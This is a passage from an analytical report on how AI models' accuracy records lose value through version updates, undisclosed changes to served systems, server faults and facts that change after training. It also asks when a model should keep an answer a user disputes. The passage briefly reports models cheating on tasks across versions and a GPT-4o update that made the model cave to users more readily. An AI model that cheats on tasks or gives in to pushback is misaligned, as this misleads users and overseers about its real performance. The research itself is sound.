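| SuperGPQA | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
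| SuperGPQA | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Omni-MATH | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| Omni-MATH | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
| IFBench | GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| IFBench | GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Every update produced both gains and losses on every test. Xu and Wu chose these tests because the models answered many of the questions correctly only some of the time. In a preliminary check of MMLU-Pro, the test that Cacioli used, only 2 of 30 questions had such mixed results. Frontier models probably show far fewer gains and losses on easier material.

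Asking every question 50 times is impractical for most companies. Xu and Wu simulated a smaller test by picking one answer per question from each version. Across all their comparisons, this test showed 175 apparent losses, but only 87 were among the 202 reliable ones. A company that compared two versions this way would miss more than half of the reliable losses, and about half of the losses it found would not be reliable.

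Xu and Wu also break down the SuperGPQA results by subject. In science, with 180 questions, accuracy went from 62.8% to 63.4% and then to 62.9%, so a record from any of the three versions would have been close to accurate for the other two. In engineering, with 135 questions, it rose from 66.5% to 70.3% and stayed there. In medicine, with 57 questions, it fell from 71.3% to 68.1% and then rose to 74.4%. The fall is equivalent to about two questions going from always right to always wrong.

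Accuracy in law appears to have changed most, from 37.3% to 61.3% and then 55.3%, but the test had only six law questions. If one of them goes from always wrong to always right, the score rises by 17 points. The breakdown is therefore almost no help in judging whether GPT-5.4's record in law could apply to GPT-5.5. In subjects with more questions, accuracy changed by a few points at most, which hardly affects the odds that an answer is right when accuracy is 65–70%.

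Small samples can also suggest losses that never happened. An early draft of *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) included a large drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 in how well they avoided giving unwanted advice. According to the paper, the two models had only four test scenarios in common. When both were tested on the same scenarios, the newer model did better.

There is little other evidence by subject. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) notes that earlier medical studies each looked at only one point in a model's line of versions. *From Mutation to Medication* (2026) is an exception. It tested whether models recommend cancer drugs that a tumour's mutation makes ineffective. GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o at telling these cases from ones where the drug should work. Yet it strongly recommended an ineffective drug, without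 qualification, in 11.9% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 5.8% for GPT-4o. Being better overall at telling the cases apart is therefore a poor reason for GPT-5 to insist on a firm recommendation when a doctor objects.

Newer versions also do worse on some tasks that require judgement. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), agreement with human essay markers rose from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell from 4.5 to 4.6 by more than it had risen. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tested how well models imitate people answering a survey, and the newest release scored lower than its predecessor in eight of ten model lines.

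The same update can raise or lower accuracy depending on the instructions the model is given. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested how well models grade the relevance of a passage to a search query. When the models were asked for a grade directly, exact agreement with human graders fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 Mini. When they worked through a fixed list of questions about each passage, agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. A company that changes both its model and its instructions therefore has two reasons to repeat its tests.

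*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tests how well a predecessor's record predicts its successor's, though for cheating on tasks rather than for accuracy. Across 38 versions, predicting a version's cheating rate from the previous version's rate gave an average error of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 27.9 points when using the average of all versions. Even the smaller error would make an accuracy record useless for deciding whether to hold firm. Accuracy is probably more stable than cheating, as it was in the large SuperGPQA subjects.

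### Predicting which answers will be lost

A company that could tell which answers an update had made wrong could keep the new version's gains and avoid its losses. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs of these errors in five updates of small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. On MMLU-Pro, the new versions got wrong 25% to 29% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a school maths test, the range was 2.6% to 23.6%.

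Some of the MMLU-Pro questions that Gemma 1.1 got right and Gemma 2 got wrong were probably lucky guesses by Gemma 1.1, which got only 29% of the questions right. If Gemma 1.1 could answer some questions and guessed the rest from ten options, about 27% of its right answers were luck, and Gemma 2 was not especially likely to repeat them. This may be why Gemma 2 missed a quarter of the questions Gemma 1.1 had got right, even though its overall accuracy was 14 points higher.

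The simplest warning sign that a new version has lost a correct answer is low confidence in its own answer. Sheng and Lu measured how often a question that only the old version got right looked riskier than one that both versions got right. Guessing would score 50%. Low confidence scored 82% to 85% on MMLU-Pro but was less reliable on maths and programming. For those tasks, comparing the probabilities that the two versions assigned to the same written answer sometimes helped, but no sign worked best for every task and update.

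These scores depend on knowing which questions the old version answered correctly, and a company rarely knows this for a user's question. When the old version was right, any mistake by the new version is a new one, so a signal only has to detect mistakes. Across all questions, the signal must also distinguish new mistakes from those both versions make. Without an answer key, the confidence score on MMLU-Pro fell to between 59% and 63%.

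Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. For the update from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, this recovered five of the 17 lost answers on a set of 164 programming problems. It also gave up about two answers that only Gemma 2 had got right, so accuracy rose by 1.8 points. For a Llama update on another programming test, the method recovered eight lost answers but gave up eight that only the new version had got right. For a Qwen update on school maths, it lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and using low confidence as the only warning sign would have caught more of the lost answers. Sheng and Lu picked these three cases and their warning signs after seeing the results, so a company should expect smaller gains.

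The same signs could help a steadfastness policy without sending any question back. If a user objects to an answer that looks like a loss, the model could recheck it even in a subject where its record is good. Nobody has shown that this works, and at 59% to 63% the signs would often be wrong.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

It can be hard to say what an update changed, as the best-known case of a model apparently getting worse shows. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI offered by name. They asked each snapshot whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

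Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test of whether GPT-4 could identify primes were prime. When they tested both snapshots on 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot called almost every number prime and the June snapshot called almost every number composite. In their view, neither snapshot could really test for primes, and the update had only changed GPT-4's default answer.

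*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) first tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers, and the share it recognised fell from 97.6% for the March snapshot to 2.4% for the June snapshot. The revised study added 500 composite numbers, and the drop in overall accuracy was smaller, from 84.0% to 51.1%, because the share of composites recognised rose from 70.4% to 99.8%.

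The March snapshot did much better on these composites than on Narayanan and Kapoor's, probably because these were easier. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a divisor below 30. A model that called every number prime unless it was even or ended in 5 would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. The matching score doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this method. Chen and colleagues inspected eight of its answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, while Narayanan and Kapoor object that it listed the possible divisors without trying them.

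Which snapshot looks better depends on the mix of questions. Only 11% of the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so a model that calls nearly every number composite scores well on numbers picked at random. The last row of the table is calculated from the revised study's results, and all figures are percentages.

| Numbers | March accuracy | June accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6 | 2.4 |
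| 500 primes and 500 composites | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 73 | 89 |

The June snapshot would be more accurate for a user who asks whether random numbers are prime. The 97.6% and 2.4% records measured how often each snapshot answered "prime", so they are of little use to a model deciding whether to defend an answer.

The update did change how GPT-4 responded to Chen and colleagues' instruction to think step by step. Its answers about primes averaged 638 characters in March but four in June, little more than a yes or no. The effect is clearest on a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. With the instruction, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, whereas without it accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%. Most of the loss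 therefore came from GPT-4 no longer writing out its working.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do given some prompt, from its behaviour, what it does given a particular prompt. They argue that capability comes mainly from the long first stage of training, which developers rarely repeat, while later, cheaper training can easily change behaviour. The study's programming results fit this argument. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as written fell from 52% to 10% because the June snapshot added formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%. More recently, Xu and Wu found a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 3.9-point drop in following instructions almost vanished when the grading ignored small formatting differences.

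An accuracy record measures the answers a model actually gives, so 35.2% was the right figure for a user who asked the June snapshot about happy numbers in the same way, even if the snapshot could have done better. The reason for the errors matters once the user objects. A model that has lost an ability will correct few of its mistakes when it reconsiders, but one that has only stopped writing out its working could correct many of them if the objection makes it work through the problem. An update can therefore change the correction rate as well as the accuracy, and a company that retests only the accuracy may still set the wrong threshold for when the model should keep its answer.

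## Systems that change under an unchanged name

A company could retest its model after every announced update and still have an outdated accuracy record, because the system may change between announcements. The weights are only one part of what produces an answer. Other software adds instructions, may look up documents, routes the request to a server and can block the reply. Testers measure all of this together on one day, then publish the score under a name that usually identifies only the weights.

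### Layers of a deployed system

The table lists the parts of a system that shape an answer, and whether a snapshot name normally keeps each one fixed.

| Layer | What it does | Fixed by a snapshot name? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how probable each next token is | Yes |
| Numerical precision | Rounds the weights and calculations to save memory and time | Not always, because hosts may round differently |
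| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | No |
| Routing | Picks the server, and sometimes the model, for each request | No |
| Retrieval | Supplies search results or documents | No |
| Safety filters | Block a request or send it to another model | No |
| Reasoning budget | Limits how long the model works before it answers | No, because companies can adjust the settings |

Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights behind a model ID will never change. It adds that the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the code that picks a token from the model's probabilities) can change, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

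The same weights can also run differently at different companies. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Together AI discloses the number format in which it hosts the model, but Groq, another host, does not. Unlike OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default.

Safety filters can affect some domains much more than others. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early estimate that more than 95% of sessions involve no such switch. That share is presumably lower among biologists, so Fable 5's accuracy record in biology may be a poor guide to many of the answers they get.

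Retrieval matters a great deal in a subject like tax. Manrique and colleagues tested models on Colombian law without internet access, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek adds web search to its model in its own app. A model that can look up the tax rule on gifts may be right far more often than its record without search suggests, unless the search tool fails or returns a bad page.

Routing can even change the model mid-conversation. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, when the company withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. If the woman had reopened an old conversation to object, a newer model would have judged her objection to the old model's answer. The relevant figures would then have been the old model's accuracy record and the new model's cave rate and correction rate.

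### Snapshots and aliases

A model's weights can change while its name stays the same if the name is an alias. Between May 2024 and July 2026, other companies' software could reach DeepSeek's main model under the name "deepseek-chat". DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists eleven successive models behind that name, from DeepSeek-V2-0517 to V4-Flash. Customers got each new model without editing their software.

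For some of these changes the log gives scores before and after. The odds in the table are calculated from them.

| Date | Test | Before | After | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | MATH | 55.0% | 71.0% | 1.2 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| December 2024 | MATH-500 | 74.8% | 82.8% | 3.0 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| March 2025 | MMLU-Pro | 75.9% | 81.2% | 3.1 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| March 2025 | GPQA | 59.1% | 68.4% | 1.4 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |

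In each case, a model that relied on the old record would have been too ready to give up correct answers. Every before-and-after comparison in the log shows an improvement, but DeepSeek chose which tests to report. Since other companies' updates have produced losses as well as gains, the log is weak evidence that no subject got worse.

DeepSeek announced these changes, but an announcement only helps people who read it, and a record stored in a system prompt stays the same until somebody edits it.

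The form of a model's name doesn't show whether it is an alias. "deepseek-v4-flash" includes a version number, yet DeepSeek replaced the preview model behind it with a retrained one in July 2026, and since September has sent requests for that name to V4.1 Flash. Anthropic's "claude-sonnet-4-5" and "claude-sonnet-4-6" both lack a date, but the first is an alias and the second is a snapshot. Anthropic changed its naming system between the two, and says people commonly mistake the new names for aliases.

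Some developers disclose these changes. OpenAI's *Changelog* says the company will regularly update the snapshot behind "chat-latest", and lists releases under that name on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. An accuracy record for "chat-latest" is therefore of little use without a date. OpenAI recommends a named model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, for commercial use.

### What companies disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined how well outsiders can follow such changes at nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, published change logs and the link between safety reports and deployed models. Scores averaged 16.4 of 37 points (44.4%) and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

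| Practice | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Use names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Document a name that customers can use to get one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently refers to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot tested in a safety report | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that the served system is the one tested | 0 |

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers could request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the report doesn't say which results are for that snapshot. Anthropic is the only company that named a tested snapshot, but some of its results are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

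The scorecard concerns safety tests, but accuracy records have the same problem. Outsiders who run their own tax test can write down the date and the snapshot name they requested, but they have to trust the company that the answers came from that snapshot. None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot the chatbot uses, so a record measured through the programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses, may not apply to the chatbot.

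One rater did all the scoring, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. Some counts are also unclear, since the paper says both that three companies document changes in the behaviour of existing models and that four do. The average of 44.4% depends on which questions are on the scorecard and how many points each is worth, so the individual findings are more informative. The zero for outside verification is fairly convincing because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. They found no public method of verification, which does not mean that any company was serving the wrong model.

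Testers can in principle verify that a model has not changed since they tested it. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployed version by a hash (a code computed from its contents) and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall say that a tester who records the hash can later confirm that the served version is identical to the one tested.

Six of the nine companies also restrict independent testing in their terms of service, either by banning benchmarking outright, as Cohere does, or through broader clauses against building competing products.

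### Detecting a change from outside

When a company doesn't announce a change, outsiders can look for one in the model's output. The obvious method is to repeat a benchmark every day, but this is expensive. One project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper method. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some companies will return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities along with the reply. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, because a server processes many users' requests together and different requests may go to different hardware. The method therefore compares averages:

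1. Every hour, send the model the single letter "x", ask for a one-token reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Companies return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Average each token's log probability over 24 hourly replies, then over the next 24. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
3. Find the difference between each token's two averages, ignoring its sign, and average these differences over all the tokens. Call the result *S*.
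4. Report a change if *S* is above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its own recent average.

Suppose only two tokens ever appear on the lists. The first token's average goes from −0.4 to −1.9 and the second's from −1.6 to −0.3. The differences are 1.5 and 1.3, so *S* is 1.4. That is above the threshold of 1.0, and it counts as a change if *S* is normally small and steady for this model. The first token's probability has fallen from about 67% to 15%, and the second's has risen from 20% to 74%. To reach the threshold, a typical token's probability must rise or fall by a factor of about 2.7, so the method as used here does not detect small changes.

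Log-probability tracking can be very sensitive without such a strict threshold. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by training them a little further, deleting some weights or adding random noise. They measured how often each method gave an altered model a higher reading than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 50%. Log-probability tracking scored 91.5%, while comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 87.8%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so tracking may not be better at finding changes, but it is cheaper: at GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

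Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 probable changes on 29 of the endpoints. The table gives the results for all ten companies. An endpoint-year is one endpoint monitored for a year, or two monitored for six months each.

| Company | Changes per endpoint-year | Changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
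|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 42.8 | 189 |

OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes. At the average rate they would have had about six, so they were probably more stable than most. Hyperbolic also showed none, but it would have had only one or two at that rate, so this could be luck. The single DeepSeek endpoint was observed too briefly to judge its stability.

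Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download. The host controls the rest of the system, so a hosted model can behave differently even though its published weights stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

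The sample leaves out most of the market. Only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, returned log probabilities.

### Changes in output and changes in accuracy

None of these 37 changes is known to have made a model more or less accurate. The letter "x" has no right answer, so a shift in the reply to it isn't evidence of how the model now does on tax questions. Suppose a model gives "no", the correct answer to the woman's question, a probability of 70%, and a change in the host's software lowers that to 60%. If the system always picks the most likely answer, it will still say no and be just as accurate on the question, but if it picks at random according to the probabilities, it will be right 60% of the time instead of 70%.

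The rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year is not the rate at which accuracy records become wrong, because some changes may not affect accuracy. One seemingly trivial change at Chutes altered the displayed tokens but not their probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the system converts tokens to text. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing its weights. A tracker might detect a change like that even if every answer stayed correct.

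A system can also lose accuracy without triggering the alarm. If a company cuts the reasoning budget, the first token may have the same probabilities as before. A fault that affects one request in a hundred will seldom affect the hourly "x" request. No text-only test could have detected OpenAI's fix for a bug in how GPT-5.4 processes images.

More direct evidence is scarce. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write the same database function on consecutive days. The first version passed all their tests and the second failed one. They suspect a silent change. But they found that identical requests sometimes produced a passing result in one attempt and a failing one in another, so the difference could easily be chance. They point out that an outsider can't tell whether such a difference comes from new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the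 servers or ordinary randomness.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed between the tests. Although this isn't a change in accuracy, a change in behaviour can still matter to a steadfastness policy if it makes the model give in more readily, as a 2025 update of GPT-4o did.

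### Temporary losses of quality

In August and September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and some of Anthropic's other models got worse for some users while their names stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the company's servers.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic made this worse on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server during the episode. The share of requests affected was much lower on other companies' services, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

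Anthropic doesn't report how much less accurate the misrouted answers were. If Sonnet 4 was normally right 90% of the time and misrouted answers were right 70% of the time, its overall accuracy in the worst hour, when 16% of requests were misrouted, would have been 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.70, or 86.8%. Its odds of being right would have fallen from 9:1 to 6.6:1. When only 0.8% of requests were misrouted, as at first, accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 percentage points, which no ordinary benchmark could detect.

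Some users fared much worse than the average. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same exchange were likely to go there too. On the same assumption, the odds of a right answer for those users were only 2.3 to 1. If they objected, the faulty server would probably have handled the objection too. In the worst hour, misrouted requests were 16% of the traffic but would have produced 36% of the wrong answers.

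The other two faults affected how the system picked tokens. One occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies. The other arose in code that searches quickly for the most probable tokens. A mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit calculations had earlier made the system sometimes drop the most probable token. When Anthropic fixed this and removed a temporary workaround, it exposed a deeper bug that could have the same effect. On a yes-or-no tax question, dropping the most probable token could turn a confident, correct "no" into a "yes". The weights would still make "no" the more probable answer, so asking again might well produce the correct answer.

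Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company fixed most of the faults by mid-September. An accuracy record from July would have been wrong for some users in late August and right again a few weeks later. A record measured on a faulty server would have become stale as soon as Anthropic repaired the server.

A second episode, in spring 2026, involved settings as well as a fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes:

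- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April, after users complained.
- On 26 March, it began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. This was meant to happen once per session, but a bug repeated it at every turn until 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

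These changes did not affect the API. A record measured through the API would have remained accurate for API customers but overstated the same model's performance in Claude Code.

The bug that deleted earlier reasoning is especially relevant to pushback, because a model that has lost its reasoning for an answer can't check that reasoning when a user objects. It has to work the problem out again or give in, so its cave rate and correction rate may both change even if its first answers are as good as before. A lower reasoning budget could have a similar effect, as shorter replies did in Lee's experiments.

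### Why companies keep the same name

The most common reasons for changing a system without renaming it are convenience and speed. When DeepSeek merged two models in 2024, it kept the old names working so that customers would not have to change their software. Anthropic's *Models overview* offers aliases for convenience during development and testing. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

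In January 2026, OpenAI shortened two thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. It also shortened a third, Extended, by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. The company says it adjusts these settings periodically to balance quality against speed. Results from a December test at the Extended setting would have been out of date for almost a month, even though the names of the model and the setting had not changed.

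Cost is a more contentious reason. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some providers may quietly round the weights more coarsely to save money, or switch to smaller models at busy times. Their data can't show whether any did. Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. OpenAI openly uses a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, when paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking reach their usage limits.

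Companies also change systems for safety, and sometimes have a reason not to tell users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which describes measures that limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. Fortune (2026) reports that users would not have seen any sign of the measures, that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that the company decided to make them visible after criticism. Almost no accuracy record would have changed noticeably. But on that one subject, the model would have been less useful by design than its record implied, and users would have had good reason to object to a poor answer.

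Giving a system a new name after every adjustment would force customers to edit and retest their software constantly. A dated public entry for each change would be less disruptive. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies log every change to components such as system prompts, routing and reasoning budgets within a fixed period, and repeat their full tests when a model's abilities shift by more than a set amount. They expect companies to resist because the rules would cost money and limit their freedom to make changes. A log would be only a partial remedy. It would probably have listed the traffic change of 29 August 2025 as routine, and even Anthropic did not immediately connect that change with the complaints that followed.

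## How fast a record loses its value

A log of changes would show a company that its accuracy record is old, but not how well the record still predicts the current model's accuracy. Suppose a model got 900 of 1,000 new tax questions right last spring, and its developer has replaced it twice since. The company shouldn't treat 90% as the current figure, but it shouldn't ignore the record either, because the successor to a model that was good at tax law is probably still fairly good at it.

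A record decays as uncertainty grows about a deployed system's present accuracy in the time since its last test. This can happen even while accuracy rises, if every new version is better than the last but nobody has measured by how much. Accuracy can also fall without the record decaying. If a company somehow knew that an update had lowered accuracy by exactly five points, it could subtract them, and the record would be as informative as before.

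### Three causes of decay

New versions probably cause most of the decay. DeepSeek released eleven successive models under one name in about 26 months, a change roughly every two and a half months.

Undisclosed changes are harder to allow for. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 probable changes per endpoint-year, but the effect of these changes on accuracy is unknown. Some undisclosed changes are temporary, as Anthropic's server faults were, so their effects don't accumulate as those of successive versions can.

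The world also changes while the model's weights stay the same. The rule that a gift isn't income for the recipient has been US law for over a century. But whether the woman's father must file a gift tax return depends on an annual exclusion that rises with inflation, and a model trained two years ago may give an old figure. A company that stays on one snapshot avoids the decay that new versions bring, but its model's knowledge of the law becomes more outdated every year. The answer key also goes out of date, so a company that reuses last year's key may mark a correct answer about this year's exclusion as wrong.

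### Facts that change after training

The closest measurement to the tax case comes from Germany. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about provisions that the legislature had amended after November 2024. The training data of the two models they tested had ended by then. The questions covered six statutes, including the Income Tax Act. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The objection is valid, but before January 2025 it would have needed a handwritten signature.

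Without outside help, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome on 40% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions had only two possible outcomes, so guessing would have done better than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 scored so low because it confidently applied the old rule to questions where that rule gives the wrong result. It never declined to answer, while Claude declined 22 times. When the researchers supplied the provisions in force on the date of the case, both models reached the right outcome at least 83% of the time. Ordinary web search helped much less, raising GPT-5.1 to 47% and Claude to 63%.

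These figures are weak evidence about German law as a whole, because Prior and colleagues picked only questions whose answers had changed. The effect on a record depends on how often users ask such questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time about unchanged rules and 40% of the time about changed ones. If 2% of users' questions depend on a changed rule, its overall accuracy is 89%, a negligible drop. If 10% do, its accuracy is 85%, and the odds of a right answer fall from 9:1 to 5.7:1. For questions about changed rules, the odds are only 0.67:1, so a user who objects to one of those answers is probably right to do so.

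Medical evidence suggests that accuracy declines gradually for newer information, which is harder to allow for than a sharp drop at the end of the training data. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, compared successive editions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got more recent, with no sudden drop where a model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because recent guidelines appear less often in training data than established ones, which other authors have had years to cite. The explanation is plausible, although the trend compares different guidelines from different years, so it could partly reflect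 harder questions.

A small test of Indian contract law supports the same conclusion. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.2 got all 20 cases on two settled topics right but only seven of ten on a topic that Parliament had amended in 2018, years before the model's training ended. Ten cases are very few, but they suggest that a model can still apply a replaced rule even when the new one is old enough to be in its training data.

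Newer models don't automatically fix this, because some questions are about the past. A person filing a late tax return, for example, needs the rules for the year the return covers. Prior and colleagues also wrote 113 questions whose facts predate an amendment, and GPT-5.2, a newer model, reached the right outcome on half of them unaided. In the medical study, accuracy on superseded guidelines was 25% to 54% of accuracy on current ones, even though the questions named the year.

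Looking up the current rule helps, but a model also has to apply what it finds. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the revised guideline along with the question. Qwen3-4B, a small model, recognised the revision in 91% of its responses but applied it fully in only 59%. The strongest model still had a gap of 20 points between the two rates. So a company can't assume that adding a search tool stops its record from going out of date.

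Models can score lower on recent questions even when the answers don't change over time. In *Puzzling-Bench*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on riddles, ciphers and other puzzles from a public website. The models scored 6 to 24 points lower on puzzles posted after April 2026 than on those from 2020 or earlier, though only three of the drops were larger than chance would explain. The models may have seen the old puzzles in training, or the site's puzzles may have got harder. Sharma and colleagues say their data can't separate these two explanations.

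Measuring a question's age against the end of a model's training is also inexact. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model may know about events from a few months after the date its developer states, and some developers state no date. Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about events after their training. In *LLMLagBench* (2025), the share they declined ranged from 13% for Gemma 3 4B to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Old training data does the most harm to a steadfastness policy when a model answers such questions, because a model that declines has no wrong answer to defend.

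### A simple model of drift

A rough model can show how quickly an old score loses its value. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. At 90% accuracy, the odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.20. Suppose each version update changes a domain's log-odds by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of *t*. If the changes are independent, their variances add, so *k* updates contribute a variance of *k* times *t*².

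Take *t* = 0.3, which is an assumption. A typical update then multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.35, moving a model from 90% to either 92.4% or 87.0%. The value of a test with *n* = 1,000 questions and accuracy *a* = 0.90 after one update follows in four steps:

1. Find the variance that comes from the test's limited size. In log-odds this is 1/[na(1 − a)], or 1/90, which is 0.011.
2. Find the variance from the update. This is 0.3², or 0.090.
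3. Add them to get 0.101.
4. Work out how many fresh questions would leave the same variance. This is 1/[0.101 × a(1 − a)], or about 110.

This last figure is the record's effective sample size, *E*. The steps reduce to one formula:

1/E = 1/n + k · a(1 − a) · t²

The table gives the results for the same test after more updates. The ranges contain the model's present accuracy and odds with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

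| Updates since the test | Worth in fresh questions | Accuracy | Odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 88.0% to 91.7% | 7.3 to 11 |
| 1 | 110 | 82.8% to 94.4% | 4.8 to 17 |
| 2 | 58 | 79.3% to 95.5% | 3.8 to 21 |
| 4 | 30 | 73.2% to 96.7% | 2.7 to 30 |

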